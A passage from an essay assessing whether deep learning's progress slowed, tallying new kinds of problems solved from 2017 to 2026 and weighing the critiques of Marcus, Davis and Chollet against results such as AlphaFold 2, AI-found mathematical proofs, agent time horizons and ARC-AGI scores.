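The sceptics who wrote between 2017 and 2019 had noticed a real slowdown. By the tests applied above to the burst of 2012 to 2016, deep learning solved no clearly new kind of problem in those three years and only two arguably new ones. It then solved six clearly new kinds between 2020 and 2025.

| Year | Problem | Method | Added to the narrow toolkit | Measured result | New in kind? |
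|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Realistic pictures of people who do not exist | Two convolutional networks trained against each other (Nvidia) | Nothing essential; the method dates from 2014 | Faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | Arguable |
| 2019 | The team computer game Dota 2 at professional level | LSTM and reinforcement learning (OpenAI Five) | Almost nothing but computing power | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Arguable |
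| 2020 | Text tasks set by a few examples | Next-word prediction (GPT-3) | Transformer, web text, scale | 86.4% on guessing a passage's last word; previous best 68.0% | Clear |
| 2020 | Shapes of proteins with no known relatives | AlphaFold 2 | Attention, built-in geometry | Median of 87.0 out of 100; a little under 60 in 2018 | Clear |
| 2021 | Short programs from descriptions | Next-word prediction on code (Codex) | Transformer, public code | 28.8% of 164 problems at the first attempt; GPT-3 solved none | Clear |
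| 2022 | Pictures from descriptions | Diffusion, which learns to remove noise from images | Diffusion, Transformer, captioned web pictures | Google's Imagen scored 7.3 for distance from real photographs, where lower is better; the first DALL·E scored about 18 | Clear |
| 2022 | Open-ended written requests | Reinforcement learning on people's preferences (InstructGPT) | Transformer, human comparisons | Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time | Arguable |
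| 2023 | Ten-day weather forecasts | Graph network (GraphCast) | Graph network, 39 years of reconstructed weather | Beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures | No |
| 2024 | Olympiad proofs | Reinforcement learning with a proof checker (AlphaProof) | Transformer, proof checker | 28 points out of 42; other systems scored 35 in 2025 | Clear |
| 2025 | Software jobs lasting hours | Language models that use tools | Transformer, training on automatic tests, tools | See below | Clear |
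| 2026 | Famous open problems in mathematics | Language models, with proof checkers | As for olympiad proofs, with more computing power | Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and others proved | Arguable |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Dota 2 has the same kind of training signal as Atari but adds teammates, hidden information and 45-minute games. Research mathematics uses the same sort of data and output as olympiad mathematics, so someone counting strictly would treat it as progress on the same problem. Weather forecasting fails the first test because conventional forecasts were already useful. GraphCast made forecasts more accurate and greatly reduced the computation they require.

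### Text tasks from a few examples

In 2015, a program that classified film reviews and one that answered questions each needed its own labelled examples, often tens of thousands. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues described in May 2020, could attempt both tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, the text that a user types in.

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token. The sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima" trains the network to predict "capital" from "The", "of" from "The capital", and so on to "Lima". The text contains every answer, so nobody has to label anything. At each position the network gives a score to each of about 50,000 possible tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. If the network gives "Lima" a probability of 0.2 and "Cusco"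 0.5, gradient descent raises the score for "Lima" in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the score for "Cusco" in proportion to 0.5.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict 300 billion tokens of text, 250,000 times the number of labels in ImageNet. Most of those tokens are easy to predict or teach the network little, but the web also contains translations printed beside their originals, questions followed by replies, and reviews that end in a verdict. A network that predicts such pages well has to learn some of what it takes to translate, answer questions and judge, even though nobody specified those tasks.

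A prompt can then bring out these abilities. After "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", the likeliest continuation is "late". The weights do not change while the network processes the prompt. Attention lets the prediction at the last arrow use the earlier pairs, so the examples take the place of a labelled training set. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples of each task in its prompt. BERT, a 2018 model, scored 69.0 after training on about 125,000 labelled examples. The best specially trained system still scored 89.0, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

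GPT-3 is an unusually clean test of the sceptics' argument because its design was nearly the same as that of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Brown's team also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same text. The version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model, which differed only in size, got 80%. The sceptics' exception for "something new" does not cover this success, at least if one starts counting in 2019.

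Counting from 2015 gives a different answer. Pretraining on unlabelled text was within the narrow toolkit, and two Google researchers had tried it with LSTMs that year. But Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs kept up with Transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage and fell behind on later ones. Learning from a prompt depends on those later tokens, because the examples come first. So the narrow toolkit would probably have been slowest to improve at this ability. The wide toolkit produced it without a search program, proof checker or other outside tool.

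Codex followed a year later and was a GPT model trained further on public code. Chollet had ruled out learning to program from descriptions, even with millions of descriptions matched to finished code. OpenAI collected no such matched set for the main training. Ordinary files, with comments next to the code they explain, were enough for the model to start learning the task.

### The shapes of proteins

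A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have been given the amino acid sequences of proteins and tried to predict their shapes, which laboratories have found but not yet published.

The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 80%, 90%, 98% and 100% scores 92. Researchers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

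DeepMind's two entries come close to a controlled comparison of toolkits. Its 2018 system, built entirely from the narrow toolkit, used a very deep residual convolutional network to estimate the distance between each pair of amino acids, then adjusted a model of the chain until it matched those estimates. It won, with a median score a little under 60 on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

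AlphaFold 2 works in four stages:

1. A conventional search program looks through databases for related sequences from other species. If a change at position 30 tends to go along with a change at position 95, those two amino acids probably touch.
2. A network of 48 blocks keeps two tables, one for the related sequences and one for every pair of positions, and uses attention to update each from the other. Some of its operations work on triangles of positions. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C, and the design makes it easy to learn constraints of this kind.
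3. Another network places each amino acid in space, giving it a position and an orientation.
4. The system feeds its result back to the start and repeats the calculation three times.

The team removed components one at a time and found that several mattered, so no single one explains the result. Because the whole network trains by backpropagation, the wide toolkit accounts for most of it. But the database search in the first stage is ordinary software, and accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

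Of all the cases since 2017, this one best fits the idea of a fixed stock of problems. The contest was 26 years old, and the public archive of about 170,000 known structures dated back to 1971. The problem had long lacked a method that could solve it. But the databases of related sequences had grown enormously since 2012 as DNA sequencing became cheap, so part of what made the problem solvable was new.

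### Learning from answers that a computer can check

A model that learns by predicting text will learn to write plausible wrong steps along with right ones, since people write both. For mathematics the laboratories therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published one recipe in January 2025:

1. Take a problem with a known answer, such as a whole number.
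2. Have the model write several solutions, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions differ.
3. Run a simple program that gives 1 to a solution with the right final answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
5. Use backpropagation to make every token in the solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

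Suppose a model chooses approach A, which always works, a quarter of the time, and approach B, which never works, the rest of the time. In eight attempts, two score 1 and six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. With a step size of 1, the update raises the chance of choosing A from 25% to 44%. Another round raises it to about 68%.

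If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The 2015 Atari program failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason. An untrained network that chose tokens at random would never reach a correct solution to an examination problem, so this method could not have worked without pretraining. A pretrained model is right some of the time, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, published the basic rule for step 5 in 1992.

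DeepSeek applied the recipe to a pretrained model and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The share of problems the model got right rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method's obvious weakness is that it gives full marks to a solution with bad reasoning and an answer that is correct by luck.

It also can't grade a proof, because a proof has no final number. One remedy is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by explicit rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this as an older, more literal style of computing, unlike the statistical kind in an AI model, so Lean is outside both toolkits.

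DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trying to prove millions of statements in Lean, using a search program to explore possible steps. Its reward depended on whether Lean's kernel accepted its proofs. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate system for geometry attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. They solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in all.

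At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limits. Neither used a proof checker during the contest. Deep learning, broadly defined, could now do alone what in 2024 had looked like a success for a hybrid of neural networks and logic.

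### The research results of 2026

Olympiad problems already have known solutions. The earliest reports of AI solving open problems concerned fairly minor ones. *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), an article in 科學人, the Taiwanese edition of Scientific American, reports that a system from the company Harmonic solved a version of a problem Paul Erdős had posed about 30 years earlier and checked the proof in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, said the solution was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that in December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt said GPT-5 had solved an open problem by borrowing techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry.

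Results then came much faster. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the first somewhat famous result, on a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, to May 2026. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered million-dollar Millennium Prizes. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results.

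Yang–Mills theory came later that month. Physicists use this family of equations to describe the forces between particles, and its predictions agree very closely with experiment. Calculations usually involve approximations, such as replacing space and time with a grid of points. To construct the theory, a mathematician has to show that the results approach a definite, consistent limit as the grid becomes infinitely fine. In March 2026, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues had formalized a much simpler case in Lean, a free field, in which particles do not affect each other (*Formalization of QFT*, 2026). Seven months later, OpenAI announced a construction of the full quantum theory, without matter particles, in four dimensions.

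A committee of five physicists examined OpenAI's formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the hard question was whether the proof established the theorem that OpenAI had announced, since a computer can check that a formal proof is valid. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

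Tadeusz Balaban did most of that earlier work, developing the main techniques in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. If Witten is right, the AI did a huge amount of skilled work using a known approach. Witten thinks no such approach exists for the other half of the prize problem, the mass gap, which asks for a proof that the theory has no massless particles. He guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

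There is a separate dispute about whether the construction meets the wording of the prize. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit points out that the official statement excludes existence proofs that show only that some of the ever-finer approximations must approach a limit, and not what the limit is like. (In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, every second term is the same, so those terms approach a limit even though the whole sequence does not.) He argues that OpenAI produced a proof of this kind. His objection bears more on who deserves the million-dollar prize than on whether AI can now do difficult mathematical physics.

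The conjecture VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, and one with 13 rows and columns gives more than six billion products. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all. Because subtraction lets terms cancel, a computer can find the determinant of a table with n rows and columns using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of n.

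On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved it. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3). Leaving out a constant, that equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3). This exponent grows with n, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound is a little weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

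Both proofs end with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique for building something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it the oldest trick in the book. Neither proof uses the programme of algebraic geometry that mathematicians had spent decades building for this question, so this result, unlike the Yang–Mills construction, did not complete the route that human experts had laid out. Fortnow adds that the result gives no method for the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which he regards as far out of reach for both people and machines.

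Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the hypothesis as a claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis is that, for every n, the error in this estimate of the number of primes below n stays within roughly the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

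OpenAI's October release had included a weaker result. It limited the error in estimating the number of primes below n to n^(7/8), leaving out slowly growing factors. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the October result allows the estimate to be off by around 10²¹, or 5% of the total. The full hypothesis allows an error of about 10¹². Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the weaker proof used a lot of things people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression was that Alpöge's proof was completely different.

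Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified the proof within a day. They confirmed that the accepted formal statement was correct, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

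Experts had not expected this. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters had put the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10%.

A less famous result best shows how poorly the recent rate of progress can predict the next step. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^ω operations, and researchers have tried to find the smallest possible ω since the 1960s. The best known value was 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.37117 by August 2026. Judging by that reduction of about 0.004 in 36 years, the subject seemed exhausted. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI lowered the value to 2.25 in October, a reduction of about 0.12, and proved in November that no method using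 additions and multiplications can do better.

### Who or what found the proofs

Lean made the 2026 results credible, but the dates suggest that it was not what made them possible. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, another post by Woit, dates the Yang–Mills proof in ordinary mathematical language to 9 September and its translation into Lean to 16 October, so the language model had a proof five weeks before any checker had approved all of it.

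Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code for Navier–Stokes with the paper and found that the proofs did not match, though Hansen thought the code contained a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Proof checkers may still have mattered a lot in training, as they did for AlphaProof, but the laboratories have published too little about their newest models for outsiders to tell how much.

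The amount of human involvement varied. In Alpöge's account, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he chose the two ideas to combine and steered the work towards the right setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the collaboration lasted about six weeks. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

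It is fair to credit the wide toolkit with finding the proofs, with expert guidance in at least one important case, and an older kind of software with making it possible to trust them. The narrow toolkit did no part of the work alone, but its central procedure, backpropagation, trained every model involved.

### Software jobs that take hours

Codex could write a function of a few lines, but programmers spend much more time reading unfamiliar code, running it, finding out why it fails and changing several files without breaking the rest. Language models became useful for this work when companies turned them into agents.

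An agent is a language model in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a command, such as an instruction to open a file or run the tests. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the output to the model's prompt. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the model indicates that the task is finished. Training works as it does for mathematics, except that a suite of automatic tests replaces the known answer.

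METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-3 had a horizon of about nine seconds and GPT-4, from 2023, about five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a little under an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes that November.

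In February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is so wide because the model succeeded at nearly every task in METR's collection, which included few tasks long enough to make it fail. Later models are more capable, so the estimate is best read as a lower limit for current models. From GPT-3 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled about every five and a half months, though METR revised its tasks during that period.

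A model with a horizon of several hours cannot necessarily be left alone for that long. Opus 4.5 had an 80% chance of success only on tasks that took people 27 minutes. The same fitted curve gives it a 20% chance on tasks of about 50 hours, so its successes and failures overlap across a very wide range of task lengths. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks.

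The longest recorded jobs are in mathematics, because writing proofs in Lean is a form of programming. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in September 2026 Claude, working largely alone for 11 days, produced a complete computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean reported every mistake as it happened, and few employers can give feedback that immediate and complete.

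Outside tools matter most for agents. An agent that writes code needs a way to run it to check whether it works. File systems, compilers and test suites all existed in 2015, but no network of the time could have used them, so agents became possible because the wide toolkit changed.

### Whether the flow fell, held or rose

Sorting the cases into five-year periods gives these totals, with the earlier verdicts on Atari, Go and image classification in the first row:

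| Period | Clear | Arguable |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 1 | 2 |
| 2017–2021 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022–2026 | 3 | 2 |

On a strict count, the rate at which deep learning solved new kinds of problems did not fall. It appears to have risen after 2016, but this is less certain because the first row covers only the five successes that people usually cite, while the later rows come from a wider search. Programs that wrote captions for photographs appeared in 2014 and 2015, and DeepMind's WaveNet produced strikingly natural speech in 2016. Adding those two would bring the first row level with the others. With numbers this small, the safest conclusion is that the rate held steady. The lull from 2017 to 2019 was real, but it is consistent with the model of ready problems set out earlier.

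Other ways of counting give very different answers. Counting projects would show a decline after 2022, when general models took over. Counting individual results would show a very large increase in autumn 2026, though sources disagree on its size. For OpenAI's release of 6 October, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives 372 results, Quanta gives 377 and Understanding AI gives 706. Under the strict rule, they all belong to one kind of problem.

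Deep learning has kept solving new kinds of problem at a steady rate, but the computation used to train the largest models has grown enormously. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, or 600,000 times as many, and the largest models of 2025 took over a thousand times as many as GPT-3. The number of new kinds solved per unit of computation has therefore fallen steeply, so returns have diminished here too.

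The timing of these successes also fits a growing stock of solvable problems better than a fixed one. Of the six clear cases, only protein structure had its main data and scoring method in place well before 2012. Few-shot text tasks and writing programs from descriptions needed more web text and code than anyone could have afforded to train on in 2012. Generating pictures from descriptions needed hundreds of millions of captioned images, which researchers collected after 2015. Olympiad proofs relied on the Lean proof assistant, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s, and on a shared library of formal mathematics that volunteers began in 2017. Agents needed models good enough to succeed some of the time.

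The problems solved so far are also biased towards those where a computer can check the result. The clear cases since 2024 are proofs and software, which a model can also practise without human help. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could become able to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because their abilities might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. There is no automatic test for a wedding plan, and it takes months to find out whether the plan was any good.

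## Arguments that networks fitted to data have a ceiling

Deep learning's steady record up to 2026 doesn't rule out a later limit. Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and François Chollet each argued that there is one, because a network is a formula fitted to examples and so does well only on cases that resemble them. If they're right, more data and faster chips can delay a plateau but not prevent it. All three also proposed or ran tests, so we can check their argument against the results.

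### Inside and outside the examples

Marcus distinguishes interpolation, which fills in answers between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond the range they cover. His clearest evidence is a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy a number. The input and output were both in binary, with one input unit for each of the values 8, 4, 2 and 1. After training only on even numbers, the networks copied even numbers correctly, including some they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network output 14. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

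This follows from how backpropagation works. The last binary digit of an even number is 0, so the last input unit was always off. The weights leading from that unit therefore had a gradient of zero and stayed at their random starting values. The last output unit always had a target of 0, so it learned to stay off.

A network would have succeeded if it had used one small set of weights for all four digits, as a convolutional network does for all positions in a picture. It would have learned the copying rule from the other three digits and applied it to the last. Marcus accepts that convolution solves a similar problem, recognising an object that has moved, but he correctly points out that it is not a general solution. Still, the experiment shows a limit of one design, which people can change.

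It is also hard to say in general which cases lie outside the examples. In the geometric sense, a network interpolates when the new case is a weighted average of old ones, and extrapolates otherwise. If all the pictures have only pixels of 0 (black) or 1 (white), averaging two different pictures always gives at least one pixel between 0 and 1, so no new picture can be an average of old ones. Networks therefore extrapolate on every unseen picture of this kind, yet they classify such pictures well. A more useful definition would depend on which features a network has learned to detect, but then nobody can tell from the examples alone where it will fail.

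Marcus's ten limits fall into three groups:

| Group | Limits | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Needs a lot of data; transfers little to altered tasks; assumes a stable world | A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle |
| Reasoning | Handles nested structure badly; struggles to infer what a text leaves unstated; makes little use of prior knowledge; does not separate causes from correlations | Does sticking a pin into a carrot make a hole in the carrot or in the pin? |
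| Engineering | Is opaque; gives answers that people can't fully trust; is hard to build on | A network took a lightly defaced stop sign for a speed limit sign |

The engineering limits can keep people from using a solution that a network has found, but they don't stop the network from finding it. The limits on learning and reasoning therefore matter more to whether deep learning plateaus, and Marcus cited two experiments by other researchers as evidence for them.

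In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks that answered questions by marking words in a passage. One passage named John Elway as a winning quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a network correctly picked him out. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Sentences like this cut the networks' mean accuracy from 75% to 36%, even though they did not change the right answers. An irrelevant sentence should have had little effect on networks that followed the meaning of the passages, so these networks seem to have relied heavily on matching words.

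Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks could combine words learned separately. They trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into two steps. The networks learned "jump" on its own and "twice" with other verbs, but almost always failed at "jump twice". Marcus quotes their conclusion that such networks generalise well only when the differences between training and test are small.

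Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in Nature in 2023. They trained a Transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own words, so that it would learn to combine unfamiliar words. It then combined them about as well as people did, but it still failed when the right answer was longer than any in its training.

One of Marcus's forecasts has clearly failed. He considered networks that learn without labels, for instance by predicting the next frame of a film, and wrote that he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". GPT-3 and its successors learned mainly by predicting the next token, and they can answer many questions whose answers the text does not state.

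### The tests that would have impressed Davis

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote a book with Marcus, has studied common sense in machines for many years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he said that nobody knew how to give a computer basic common sense or represent the meaning of language and images, and that the field lacked a good theory of learning. He thought work at the time was unlikely to solve these problems "without a major turnaround", and expected solutions to take decades even after that. He wanted researchers to turn away from end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns a whole task, from raw input to final answer.

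The interviewer asked Davis what result would make him say "wow". Davis said he would be impressed by a program that could "read basic narrative text and answer questions about it", or do the same with a film. He would also be impressed by one that answered every question in a set designed to be easy for people and hard for computers.

Programs have passed the reading test. In November 2026 a reporter gave several of them that year's South Korean university entrance exam, which was too new to have been in their training text. According to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and the free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 English reading questions correctly. The free version of Perplexity got 27 right and skipped one that required reading a chart. The comparison was informal, but these passages are harder than the basic stories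 Davis had in mind.

There is less evidence on films. In February 2024 Google demonstrated its Gemini 1.5 model on *Sherlock Jr.*, a 44-minute silent comedy. When asked about a slip of paper that someone takes from a man's pocket, the model found the moment and reported what was on the paper. Google's own demonstration shows that programs can answer some questions about a film, but not how often they get them wrong.

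No program has fully passed the test of easy questions, and perhaps none can, because people can keep writing new questions that target the latest models' mistakes. The best models now answer more than 95% of one such set correctly on a single try.

The turnaround did not happen. Researchers kept training large networks on text, using more data and adding a stage of reinforcement learning, and that was enough to pass the reading test. Davis offered these tests as signs of progress toward understanding, so the results count against his forecast, even if a program might pass without representing meaning. He also said he would be surprised if AI reached human levels in all areas within 50 years, and that question remains open.

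### Familiar problems and difficult ones

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that a language model's success on any task depends on how familiar the problem is, and not at all on how difficult it is. Training stores a huge number of patterns and small procedures in the model's parameters, which are then frozen. A prompt retrieves one of these procedures. The model can therefore solve a hard problem of a common type but fail at an easy one unlike any in its training data.

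One of Chollet's examples is the question "Which is heavier, 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers?" For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. That is the answer to a trick version, common on the web, in which both weights are one kilo. Developers later corrected this case. Chollet regards such repairs as endless, and writes that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and supplying better answers.

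He also gives addition as an example. He writes that a network that has seen millions of sums still makes mistakes because it estimates answers by interpolation and never learns the exact method taught in primary school. He puts the accuracy of the best language models at about 70% when they do not run code.

This example suggests a reply to him. His objection applies best to a model that must produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can work in columns, as a child does. For 4357 + 8936, it adds 7 and 6, writes 3 and carries 1, then adds 5, 3 and the carried 1, and continues until it reaches 13,293. Each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which gives only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, so a model can become familiar with every step even when the sum is new. A network that only interpolates can therefore solve unfamiliar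 problems if it can break them into familiar steps, though it still has to choose the right steps and carry them out without error.

To measure how well systems handle unfamiliar problems, Chollet built a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI in 2018 and 2019. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented example with only two pairs and one row per grid, in which each digit is a colour and 0 is blank:

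- 3 0 0 1 becomes 3 3 1 1
- 5 0 0 0 0 2 becomes 5 5 5 2 2 2

The solver should turn 4 0 0 0 0 0 0 7 into 4 4 4 4 7 7 7 7, because each colour spreads until it meets the other. Real puzzles use larger, two-dimensional grids, and each has its own rule, so remembered answers are of little use.

The second version, from March 2025, kept this format but made the rules harder to find. The third, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains that a player must explore, work out how the game behaves, infer its goal and plan a way to reach it.

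| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 to early 2025 | Language models without a reasoning stage | From 0% to about 10% |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 76% at about $200 a puzzle; 88% at over $20,000 |
| 2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | The best models at launch | Under 1% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on the standard setup; 99.9% on an adapted one |
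| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% on the standard setup; 100% on an adapted one |
| 3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% on the standard setup |

The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, as quoted by thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The first row was once the best evidence for a ceiling. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, developers scaled up language models roughly 50,000-fold, and the score rose by only about 10 percentage points. Chollet concluded that the field needed new ideas, and he was right that larger models alone would not be enough. But then o3, a language model that wrote a long chain of thought for each puzzle, scored at least 76%. The apparent ceiling applied to pretraining without a reasoning stage, which is only one way to use deep learning.

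Chollet could still point out that models do badly on each new version at first. One would expect this if models were good only at the familiar, but low scores at launch were likely anyway, because the designers built each new version to expose what existing systems could not do. The speed of improvement is more informative. A model scored 88% on the first version about five years after its launch. Models reached 95.8% on the second within 20 months of launch, and 99.9% on the third, using the adapted setup, in six months.

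Even that speed may have arisen because models became better at adapting to novelty, or because laboratories trained them on so many similar puzzles that the format is no longer novel. Researchers could tell which by writing a new kind of puzzle, without first checking it against any model, and giving it to models that had already finished training. Familiarity with the old formats should then help much less than a general ability to adapt.

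ARC Prize does not treat the top scores as proof of general intelligence. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports ARC Prize's caution that the games are closed environments and test only a limited range of abilities.

### Whether the later systems are still deep learning

Critics also reply that the systems that recently scored well add search, computer code or proof checkers to a network, so the results show what hybrids can do and don't affect the argument about deep learning. Marcus proposed such hybrids in 2018. *Deep Learning with Python* gives AlphaGo as an example, since people wrote its search program by hand.

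A version of this dispute followed the September result. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the higher score to the harness, the ordinary program that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets a model keep notes. ARC Prize explains that the adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

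An earlier pair of scores helps separate the harness's contribution from the model's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the harness discarded its reasoning after each move and 38.3% when OpenAI preserved it.

| Model | Official or standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
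| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The settings probably differed somewhat between the two models, so the comparison is rough. Preserving the reasoning added 31 points for the older model and 37 for the newer one. Changing the model added 55 points in the first column and 62 in the second. Constantin is right that the harness matters, but the model matters more. The harness keeps the model from losing its place, but it contributes no knowledge of the games and does no searching.

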